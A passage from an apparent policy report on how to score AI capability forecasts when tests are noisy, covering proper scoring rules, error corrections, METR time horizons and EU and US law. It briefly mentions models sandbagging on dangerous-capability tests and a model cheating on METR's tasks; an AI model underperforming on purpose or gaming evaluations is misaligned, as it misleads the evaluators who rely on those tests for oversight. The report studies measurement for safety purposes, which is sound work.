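If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model will cross a threshold and it does, the forecast may still have been sensible, just as rain doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Evaluators can only score any other forecast and compare its score with those of other forecasts.

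### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. The best known is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the model crosses the threshold and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

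The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the chance is b but reports p, the score to expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

which is lowest when p equals b. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is better at telling apart forecasts of rare disasters. If the event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2.

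Measuring forecasting skill takes many forecasts. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of crossing, one forecaster always says 10% and another always says 20%. The second forecaster's score will be worse by 0.01 on average, but the difference on any one model has a standard deviation of 0.06. The average difference would likely be distinguishable from chance only after about 140 models, even if everyone knew which models had crossed. For forecasters who say 10% and 40%, about 15 models would be enough.

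### When the outcome is only probable

Now suppose nobody knows whether the model crossed, and testers put the probability at q. The forecast would score (1 − p)² if the model crossed and p² if it didn't, so its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is the same algebra as before, with the testers' probability in place of the forecaster's belief. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, it gives 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The table compares this 10% forecast with a 40% forecast, and includes the invented model that solved 39 of 50 tasks, for which q was 0.31.

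| Outcome used for scoring | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Declared crossed | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| q = 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Declared not crossed | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain p, so it is the same for every forecaster. When q is 0.5, it adds 0.25 to everyone's score, even that of a forecaster who said exactly 50%. Most of the 0.41 therefore comes from the testers' uncertainty, and it would be unfair to blame the forecaster for the whole score.

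Comparisons hold up better, because the shared term cancels. The difference between the scores of two forecasts p₁ and p₂ is

(p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2q)

so the forecast of 10% beats the forecast of 40% only if q is below 25%, halfway between them. Testers who can't say whether q is 0.3 or 0.8 can still say that the 40% forecast did better. The difference also changes in a straight line with q, so if the testers' errors in q average out to zero over many models, the average comparison will be right. If they put q too low by 0.1 every time, the forecaster who says 10% gains an undeserved 0.06 on every model.

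Using precautionary treatment as the outcome causes a much larger error. In the previous section's example, the developer treated all ten models as having crossed, though each had a 20% chance of having done so. Scoring that treatment as the outcome gives a forecast of 10% an average score of 0.81 and a forecast of 80% a score of 0.04. With q at 0.2, the expected scores are 0.17 and 0.52, so the 10% forecast is better, but scoring the treatment ranks the 80% forecast first.

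The testers also need to choose a prior to calculate q, and the forecasters' own beliefs are a bad choice because using a forecast as the prior favors that forecast. Suppose the test result is twice as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that hasn't. The 10% forecast scores better if the testers use it as the prior, since q is then 18%, but the 40% forecast scores better if they start from 40%, which gives a q of 57%.

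### What meteorologists do about faulty records

Weather forecasters have worked on this problem for longer, because their records also contain errors. Observers miss tornadoes, and pilots' reports of ice on their aircraft are unreliable. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) showed that when observations contain errors, an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. The rule can give the worse of two forecasters the better score, and it can hide a real change in skill if the quality of the observations changes over time.

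Errors in a capability test can also give a less accurate forecaster the better score. Suppose 40% of models cross a threshold, but the test misses 30% of the crossings and reports a false crossing for 5% of the other models. The test will report a crossing for 31% of models (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05). If forecasts are scored against the test's results, a forecaster who always says 25% will get a better average score than one who always gives the true rate of 40%, because 25% is closer to 31%.

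If testers know the error rates, they can correct the scores. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this. Let e₁ be the share of crossings that the test misses and e₀ the share of other models for which it reports a false crossing. With the Brier score, the corrected score after a reported crossing is

[(1 − e₀)(1 − p)² − e₁p²] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

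and after a report of no crossing it is

[(1 − e₁)p² − e₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

With the error rates above, a forecast of 10% scores 1.18 if the test indicates a crossing and −0.05 if it doesn't. A true Brier score can't be above 1 or below 0, so neither number means much alone, but their average, weighted by the probability of each test result, equals the true score. If the model really crossed, the test will detect it 70% of the time, so the average is 0.7 × 1.18 + 0.3 × (−0.05), or about 0.81, which is the Brier score of a 10% forecast for an event that happened.

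The correction gets less stable as the test gets worse. If the test misses 70% of crossings, the corrected score is 3.05 when the test reports a crossing and −0.15 when it doesn't, so a few reported crossings can dominate a forecaster's average. When e₁ and e₀ add up to 1, the test result is unrelated to whether the model crossed the threshold, and the formula would divide by zero.

The alternative is to average the ideal score over the possible true values, given the observation. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) develops this method for quantities such as wind speed, and the Brier score with q is its simplest case. An earlier version, *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018), proves that such scores vary no more from one observation to the next than scores corrected by Ferro's method.

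That stability comes from using more information. Ferro's correction needs only the error rates, while q also depends on how common crossings were expected to be. If the test were worthless, q would equal the tester's prior, and forecasters would score well for agreeing with the tester.

### Why unknown elicitation error defeats the corrections

All of these methods require an estimate of how often the observations are wrong. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* (Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, 2005) proposes a correction for errors in icing and tornado records, using error rates from gold-standard data or expert opinion. For a dangerous capability, the gold standard would be a test with the best possible elicitation, but nobody can be sure they have run one.

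Poor elicitation can hide a crossing but can't make one appear, so unless testers allow for it, their probability q that a model has crossed the threshold will be consistently too low. Suppose q should be 0.35 and the testers put it at 0.2. A forecast of 10% will then score better than one of 40%, when it should score worse. Scoring more forecasts this way only makes the wrong ranking look more reliable, and it rewards forecasters who habitually expect the least from AI.

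Liu and Chen's correction assumes that the error rates are known and are the same for every case being scored. With capability tests, the rates probably change from model to model. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a test with a fixed budget underestimates their ability by more. A model might also sandbag only on tests of the most dangerous capabilities. The miss rate could therefore be highest for the models for which a miss matters most.

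Liu and Chen also have a method for when the error rates are unknown. It estimates them from how often two or three independent judges agree, and the only other information it requires is whether the event occurs more or less than half the time. But AI evaluators often aren't independent, because they share the same weaknesses. Suppose 40% of models have crossed the threshold, and three evaluators all miss the same 30% of those models because they use the same small token budget. If they make no other mistakes, they will agree about every model, and the method will estimate that their error rates are zero and that only 28% of models have crossed.

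When the error rate is unknown, testers can still calculate the scores for every value of q they consider plausible. If q could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the 10% forecast scores between 0.25 and 0.65, the 40% forecast scores between 0.22 and 0.32, and the 40% forecast is better throughout that range. If the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, it includes 25%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the testers should leave them unranked. They could also rescore the forecasts a year later, when better elicitation may have exposed some of the crossings they missed.

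### Forecasts that give a range

People usually forecast a time horizon as a range. Suppose a developer forecasts a horizon of 4 hours for its next model, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2 and 8 hours. The test then gives a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, the same as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

The calculation is easiest in doublings, because horizons have grown exponentially. If the developer's uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle. The top of the range, eight hours, is one doubling above the middle, four hours, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 1/1.28, or 0.78 doublings. The measurement's 95% interval spans log₂(66/5) = 3.72 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the measurement has a standard deviation of 3.72/3.92, or 0.95 doublings. The interval's geometric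 midpoint is √(5 × 66), or about 18 hours, which is 2.18 doublings above the middle of the forecast.

Someone who treats 18 hours as the exact truth will divide the gap by the forecast's standard deviation alone:

2.18 / 0.78 = 2.8

Counting the measurement error means adding the two variances:

2.18 / √(0.78² + 0.95²) = 2.18 / 1.23 = 1.8

If the developer's range accurately reflected its uncertainty, a gap of at least 2.8 standard deviations would come up about once in 200 forecasts, and a gap of at least 1.8 about once in 13. The larger gap would be strong evidence that the developer was overconfident, while the smaller one is a poor result that a good forecaster would sometimes get.

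The calculation assumes that 18 hours is the best estimate. METR's own estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well below the middle of its interval even on a log scale. With 12 hours, the two gaps shrink to 2.0 and 1.3 standard deviations.

The interval also leaves out systematic error. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a consistent error in the human times. If that factor, which equals 1.2 doublings, is treated as the standard deviation of an additional error, the gap falls from 1.8 standard deviations to 1.3. Using doublings also assumes that each one represents a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found this to be roughly true above 30 minutes, but METR's longest tasks were about 30 hours, and much of the interval lies beyond that.

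Adding the variances is right only if the errors in the forecast and the measurement are independent. If the developer arrived at 4 hours by extending METR's earlier measurements, and METR's human testers were consistently slow, the forecast and the new measurement would both be too high, and much of the error would cancel when they were compared. If the developer was forecasting the number METR would publish, rather than the model's true horizon, the range of 2 to 8 hours should already have allowed for noise in the test, and adding that noise again would count it twice.

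Well-calibrated forecasts of the true value look overconfident when checked against noisy data. With the figures above, 80% ranges that contained the true horizon 80% of the time would contain the measured one only 58% of the time. To reach 80%, the forecaster would have to widen the range from 2–8 hours to roughly 1.3–12 hours. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that noise in the outcome generally makes a scoring rule favour more spread-out forecasts. The textbook also warns that forecasters may be ranked wrongly if their forecasts are checked against data with different amounts of noise. A forecaster scored on a short cyber test could rank below a worse one scored on a long coding test.

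Ferro's correction for bell-curve errors is to subtract the measurement variance from the squared gap before calculating the logarithmic score. If the forecast has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measurement is y and its error has standard deviation ω, the corrected score is

ln σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

On average, this equals the score against the true value, so it removes the reward for vagueness. But ω must be known, and like the corrected Brier score, this score can give odd results for a single forecast. If the measurement is very close to the forecast, the corrected squared gap is negative.

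### Resolution rules

Forecasters can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance what will count as the outcome. A resolution rule for a time horizon might specify METR's published 50% horizon for the released checkpoint of a named model, on the version of the test in use today, with 50 million tokens per attempt, as of 31 December. It should also name someone to settle disputes.

METR's measurements this year show how many details such a rule has to cover:

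- METR may publish a figure late or skip a release entirely because it has limited capacity. The rule has to say whether the forecast is then void or another evaluator's result counts.
- METR may correct a figure. According to METR (2026), fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the rule has to choose between the first figure and the latest one.
- The test may be too easy. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported. That doesn't settle a forecast of 20 hours.
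- The model may cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, so the rule has to say how cheating attempts count.

A rule makes it possible to decide whether a forecast was wrong, but it changes what people are forecasting. The test described earlier misses 30% of crossings and reports a crossing 5% of the time when there is none. A forecaster who believes the model has a 40% chance of crossing should therefore forecast a 31% chance that the test will report a crossing. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% should forecast 11.5%, because false crossings are then more likely than missed ones. Forecasters could publish both their forecast of the crossing and their forecast of the report. The forecast of the report can be scored when the test result comes in, and the difference between the two reflects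 the errors the forecaster expects from the test.

The person who writes the rule can also influence the result. If the rule leaves the token budget to the developer, the developer can probably decide whether a model near the threshold counts as crossing it. Fixing the budget years ahead prevents this, but the test may by then be a poor measure of what people can do with the model.

If a forecast doesn't include a rule for scoring it, someone else has to invent one. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before putting the chance at around 6%. If the deadline passes without a system that meets that definition, Anthropic could still reply that it had meant something less demanding.

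### A forecast made blind

Forecasts can be checked very strictly when the capability is simple and the models are small. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models to repeat sequences that had appeared earlier in their input, and tried to predict when each model would acquire this ability during training. The warning sign was that an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, had started to attend to the previous token. Once the measure of this behaviour reached 0.10, Howe's rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps later.

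Howe fixed the rule on one set of models and recorded it publicly, with a timestamp, before training new ones. The interval was right in all 10 runs of a wider type of model and in 9 of 10 runs of models trained on a different artificial language. The fixed delay failed when the speed of learning or the amount of data in each step changed, because the gap between the warning and the ability more than doubled. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, and this rule passed a new blind test in all 5 runs.

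Howe also tested the rule for false alarms by training models that could not acquire the ability. One artificial language was designed so that looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the original warning sign gave a false alarm in all 10 such runs on that language. Also requiring a second sign, a gradual improvement in copying, removed the false alarms.

Even here, Howe had to change the definition of the outcome. The original plan was to count the ability as having appeared when a model reached half of its own best score, but one late, unusually high score made that definition useless. Howe instead required a model to reach a fixed level in two checks in a row. The paper reports this change along with the predictions that failed.

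Developers of large models can copy the timestamps and the fixed rules, but they lack most of the other conditions. Howe could train a new model for each additional test, while a developer may have one flagship training run a year. Howe also defined the ability as the score itself, so there was no elicitation gap. No such definition exists for a forecast about whether a model can help novices make a weapon.

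### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecasts for the end of that year show how hard it is to write a clear scoring rule for a leading model. Her median for the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, she expected the horizon to be too long for METR to bound, with an actual value of probably around 40 hours. She was therefore forecasting METR's published number in the lower part of the range but the true horizon at the top.

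Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged these forecasts "much too conservative". By then, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the number literally, and gave more weight to the model having solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, "if we could measure this".

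In her review, Cotra explains how she reached her original number. In January, she had started from about 5 hours, mainly used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and then raised the result a little. She also calculates what other growth rates would have given.

| Growth rate assumed from January | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days (2019–2025) | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year | 20 hours |
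| Doubling every 118 days (since 2024) | 43 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours |

Cotra also noticed that the 5-hour figure belonged to a model released on 24 November, so all these calculations left out a month of growth. At the fastest rate, including that month would raise the result from 54 hours to about 66.

The January forecast looks much better now than it did in March. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November is very close to Cotra's median of 24. If her percentiles came from a bell curve on a log scale, 27 hours is 0.2 standard deviations above the median, and she had put the chance of a horizon over 100 hours at less than 1%. If no higher figure appears before the end of the month, the original forecast will count as excellent under a strict reading of the rule, and the correction will count as a mistake.

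That reading may underrate the correction, because 27 hours on METR's new, longer tasks may not mean the same as 27 hours on the old ones. In January, Cotra had expected new tasks to change the mix somewhat and chose not to adjust for it. Still, the true figure would have to be 3.7 times as high to reach 100 hours, and even a large error in the human times would not explain a gap that big. On current evidence, the January forecast is more likely to be right.

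Cotra also forecast progress on a different measure, expecting the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of the year. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee put the leading model at 166. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the lead, so the final result may be closer to her forecast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. These measures could give different answers about whether progress had been faster or slower than Cotra expected.

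Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. She defined this as the leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and see its progress slow by less than 25%. The definition is precise, but no company is going to try this, so the forecast will have to be scored with somebody's estimate of q. Researchers at METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether AI had even doubled the pace of progress. For some of her other predictions, about tasks that would be expensive to test, Cotra chose friends who understand current AI well as judges in advance.

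### Dividing a miss into its causes

A forecast of a horizon can miss because training produced a better or worse model than expected, because people found better ways to use the model, or because the measurement was off. These causes multiply, so on a log scale they add up. Let F be the forecast, T the model's true horizon with the tools and token budget that the forecaster had in mind, E its true horizon with the ones testers actually used, and M the published figure. Then

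log₂(M/F) = log₂(T/F) + log₂(E/T) + log₂(M/E)

The terms on the right are the parts of the miss due to training, elicitation and measurement, in doublings.

The surprise over Opus 4.6 in February can be partly divided into its causes. The long-run trend of a doubling every 212 days would have risen from 5 hours in late November to 6.4 hours by the model's release two and a half months later. METR first reported 14.5 hours, which is 1.18 doublings above that trend. METR then corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figure to 12 hours and removed 0.27 doublings of the gap. The faster growth rate of 2025 would have predicted 8.2 hours instead of 6.4, so relying on an outdated trend accounts for another 0.36 doublings. That leaves 0.55 doublings for an unusually good model, better elicitation and chance. Chance alone could easily explain this remainder, since the measurement's standard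 deviation was 0.95 doublings.

Elicitation is the hardest part to estimate from published figures. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement software engineers noticed during 2025 came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. If so, a forecaster who correctly predicted the effect of training, but nothing else, would have underestimated what people could do with the models. But when METR compared those scaffolds with its own, it found no clear gain in the time horizon.

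Testers can measure the parts more directly by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a developer forecasts 4 hours and the test gives 18, a miss of 2.17 doublings. Testers rerun the model with the budget and scaffold that the forecaster had assumed and get 10 hours, so elicitation accounts for a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 doublings. They also run an older model on the old and new versions of the test and find that the new version gives horizons 1.2 times as long, or 0.26 doublings. If there were no random error, the remaining 1.06 doublings would be due to training. METR made the second kind of comparison in January and found that new software for running the test explained only a small share of the changes in its estimates.

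The share of a gain credited to training and the share credited to a larger token budget can depend on the order in which testers make the changes. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 1 hour with a small budget and 2 hours with a large one, while a new model has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. The total gain, from 1 hour to 14, is 3.8 doublings. If testers change the model first, training accounts for 1.0 of these and the budget for 2.8. If they change the budget first, the shares are reversed. Because the new model's ability to use more tokens is a product of both causes, a reasonable compromise is to average the two orders and give each cause 1.9 doublings.

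Whether an elicitation gain counts against the forecaster depends on the wording of the forecast. A forecaster who specified 2.5 million tokens and a particular scaffold made no mistake if the model did better with 50 million, but one who forecast what the best available methods would achieve by December should have allowed for new methods. To tell these cases apart later, testers need the original checkpoint, scaffold and tasks, so the developer has to save all three when it makes the forecast.

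## What the law asks of capability forecasts, and what it could fairly enforce

The clearest legal duty to forecast what AI models will be able to do is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it must show this another way. The forecasting duty is in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

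### The European duty to forecast

The chapter calls its capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Companies that sign must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model in question has not reached. They need tiers for at least four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

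For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. For example, a company could estimate a 20% chance of exceeding its current cyber tier by June and a 60% chance by the following June, assuming its computing power keeps growing at the present rate.

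These estimates go into the company's safety framework. The EU's AI Office receives the full text within five business days of the company approving it, but the public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies must reassess the framework at least once a year and record what they change and why. After releasing a model, they must also use "best efforts" to gather information relevant to the estimates.

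A company that made a careful estimate and turned out to be wrong would not have broken the chapter's forecasting rule. The duty covers only what a company can "reasonably foresee", and one of the recitals, the introductory statements of principle, says that information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent breaches. A company would risk such a fine if it filed no estimate or made one up.

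Forecasts still affect what a company must do. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon stop being acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before it continues. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose models keep reaching tiers earlier than it predicted should therefore leave a larger margin next time.

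The chapter doesn't explain how to tell whether a model has reached a tier when the tests are inconclusive, though the answer can change what the company has to forecast. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. If Astra counts as Critical, OpenAI must define a higher level and estimate when a model will exceed it. Otherwise, it must estimate when a model will reach Critical. The AI Office could avoid this ambiguity by asking for both estimates whenever a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold without finding that it has.

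### Shared forecasts and the quality of tests

The chapter lets companies use aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates made with other developers. A taskforce of companies that signed the code discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026, but there seems to have been no public follow-up. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of the taskforce's July meeting, mentions monitoring after release and what companies may do when a competitor deploys an unsafe model, but not forecasts.

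An aggregate would make it easier to notice a company whose estimate was far from everyone else's. It could also give companies an excuse. If they all adopted the same figure and it was badly wrong, each could argue that its estimate had been reasonable because it matched the rest of the industry's.

The rules on testing are more demanding than those on forecasting. Appendix 3 requires evaluations whose results are accurate, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. The chapter's examples of good practice include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and inspecting transcripts in detail. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. They also need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores.

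These provisions address most of the errors that make a crossing uncertain, but they don't limit how large those errors can be. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but it sets no token budget or maximum width for a confidence interval. A company could satisfy every provision and still get an undetermined result.

### American laws on misleading statements

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds, but it doesn't require them to forecast capabilities. It also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were honest and reasonable when the developer made them.

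A developer's forecast that its next model won't be able to help make a biological weapon could well count as a statement about catastrophic risk. If the model then crossed the threshold, the law's exemption would protect the developer only if it had made the forecast both honestly and on reasonable grounds. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the exemption by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

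New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same prohibition and exemption and doesn't require forecasts either. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under both laws, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

Both states also penalise large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to making a forecast every six months, it could therefore be penalised for failing to make one, even though the law did not require that commitment. A forecast that turned out wrong would not breach the commitment.

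Three bills before the US Congress would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers could be liable for such harm whether or not anyone had made a forecast. Published summaries of the three bills mention no penalty for a missed forecast, and neither the EU code nor the two state laws contain one.

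A ban on misleading statements without a duty to forecast gives developers a reason to say nothing. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies will find it safer not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The exemption for reasonable statements weakens this objection, but a company's lawyers may still prefer silence to having to prove that a statement was reasonable. Europe's approach avoids this problem because companies that sign the code must give an estimate.

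### Checking forecasts during training

Before a model is finished, a regulator can find out how well its developer can predict its abilities. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for approving advanced AI models, based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training, the developer would predict the model's performance at several checkpoints, for instance on benchmarks. Each prediction would have a tolerance range, and the developer would have to give the regulator the supporting data and arguments.

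The developer would then test the checkpoints during training. If a result fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its remaining predictions. If the new predictions were much higher, it would also have to strengthen its safety and security measures. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause. Even if the developer couldn't explain the surprise, it could regain the regulator's confidence by accurately predicting the results at later checkpoints.

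Under this proposal, a wrong forecast leads to more caution instead of a fine. The developer risks a pause if it predicts too little ability and pays for unnecessary safeguards if it predicts too much, so it has a reason to be accurate. A very wide range would be less likely to be wrong, but the regulator could discourage it by requiring safeguards suited to the top of the range.

The ranges have to allow for errors in the test as well as in the forecast. Suppose a developer's predictions are typically off by 3 percentage points, and the test at each checkpoint has 400 tasks and a standard error of 2.5 points. The total error is √(3² + 2.5²), or 3.9 points, so a 95% range should extend 7.7 points either side of the prediction. If the developer allows only for forecast error, the range extends 5.9 points, and results will fall outside it 13% of the time instead of 5%. Over ten checkpoints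 with independent errors, the chance of at least one apparent miss is then 76%. With the 7.7-point range it is still 40%, so one miss should not be enough to stop training.

Checkpoints would give a regulator far more evidence than the EU's estimates do. A developer forecasting four risks once a year would take 35 years to produce the roughly 140 outcomes needed to distinguish forecasts of 10% from forecasts of 20%. Testing ten checkpoints on five benchmarks each would produce 50 results in one training run, though these would be less informative than 50 independent results because their errors would tend to be correlated.

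But a developer can predict benchmark scores accurately and still underestimate a dangerous ability. This can happen if its predictions and tests both use the same weak prompts and small token budget. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for fine-tuning and other elicitation at each checkpoint. A record of accurate predictions would show that the developer understood its training process, but the regulator would still have to check the quality of the elicitation.

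The EU code could adopt a version of this fairly easily. It already requires companies to run lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by training compute, but it doesn't require them to compare the results with earlier forecasts.

### Three standards applied to one case

Lawmakers could hold developers responsible for their forecasts by penalising bad outcomes, by penalising dishonest or unreasonable forecasting, or by requiring only that developers disclose their forecasts and keep them up to date.

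In January, the invented developer from the start of the report forecast a 10% chance that its next model would cross a biology threshold. In September, the model solved 39 of 50 tasks, which left a 31% chance that it had crossed. The developer applied the stronger safeguards, but whether the model had crossed the threshold remained undetermined.

If developers were liable for the outcome, the regulator would have to prove that the model had crossed the threshold, and it couldn't. The standard would be unfair even with a perfect test. A developer that correctly gives each of ten models a 10% chance of crossing should expect one to cross, and it would then be penalised despite forecasting well. If the law penalised only crossings that the developer had given less than a 50% chance, developers could avoid the penalty by always saying 50%, which would make the forecasts useless. A penalty based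 on a proper scoring rule would remove that incentive to exaggerate, but it would still penalise an honest developer for uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

Liability for the process would depend on what the developer knew and did in January. The regulator would look for the data behind the 10%, the alternatives the staff considered and any pressure to change the figure. If the developer's forecasting team had put the chance at 35% and a manager had changed it to 10% before filing, the developer would be liable even though nobody knows whether the model crossed the threshold. If the 10% was the team's honest estimate and the team had good reasons for it, the developer would not be liable, even if later tests proved that the model had crossed.

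A duty to disclose and update would require the developer to file the 10% forecast with its assumptions, then report the score of 39 and revise its estimate. This is the easiest standard to enforce, because the regulator mostly has to check documents and dates. It is also the easiest to satisfy without telling the regulator anything useful. A developer could file a forecast of "between 5% and 80%", list some uncertainties and update the forecast every year.

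| What happened | Liability for the outcome | Liability for the process | Duty to disclose and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reasonable 10%; result undetermined | crossing not proved | not liable | not liable |
| Honest, reasonable 10%; model clearly crossed | liable | not liable | not liable |
| Team said 35%, company filed 10%; result undetermined | crossing not proved | liable | liable only if it had to disclose the team's estimate |
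| Honest, reasonable 10%; company hid the September score | crossing not proved | not liable for the forecast | liable |

The table assumes that in every row but the last, the developer filed and updated its forecasts on time. Liability for the outcome is the worst of the three standards, since it penalises an honest developer in the second row and lets dishonest ones escape in the third and fourth. The other two work well together, because disclosure creates the records that a regulator would need to judge the process.

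Judging the process has drawbacks too. A regulator has to hire people who can recognise an unreasonable forecast, and there are few established methods to compare it with. People who know how something turned out also tend to think it was foreseeable. Developers may respond by writing less down, so the law would have to require them to keep the original estimates. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already come close to this standard for any forecast a developer chooses to publish, while the EU code combines disclosure with a requirement to justify the estimate.

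### Burden of proof

Courts need a rule for deciding cases when the evidence is inconclusive. In most civil cases in the United States, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts don't usually express as a number.

In the 50-task test, the chance of a crossing is 44% at the pass mark of 40 and 58% at 41, again assuming that every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. If the law required a regulator to show only that a crossing was more likely than not, the regulator would need a score of at least 41. If it required 95% certainty, the regulator would need at least 45. If the law instead required the developer to be 95% certain that its model had not crossed, the developer would need a score of 35 or less. Under the 95% standard, whichever side had the burden of proof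 would lose with any score from 36 to 44.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on what is at stake. Requiring a developer to show that its model is below a threshold before release makes sense if a missed crossing could kill thousands of people. Using the same rule to fine the developer for its forecast would be harsh, because the developer would lose the case whenever the test was too weak to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

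SB 53's section on misleading statements doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, but its whistleblower protections offer a useful model for dividing the burden of proof. An employee first has to show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the employer's retaliation. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A law on forecasts could similarly require the regulator to show a specific fault, such as an internal estimate that the developer withheld, before the developer has to prove that the forecast was reasonable.

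### Allowances for instrument error

Traffic law has long penalised people based on imperfect measurements. German police usually subtract 3 km/h from speed readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. British police guidance generally recommends acting only when a reading exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Breath tests have similar allowances. In England and Wales, the limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, drivers give two samples and the lower one is used, and police don't normally charge a driver whose lower reading is under 40. As a result, some drivers over the limit avoid punishment, but a driver just under it is much less likely to be wrongly convicted because of an instrument error.

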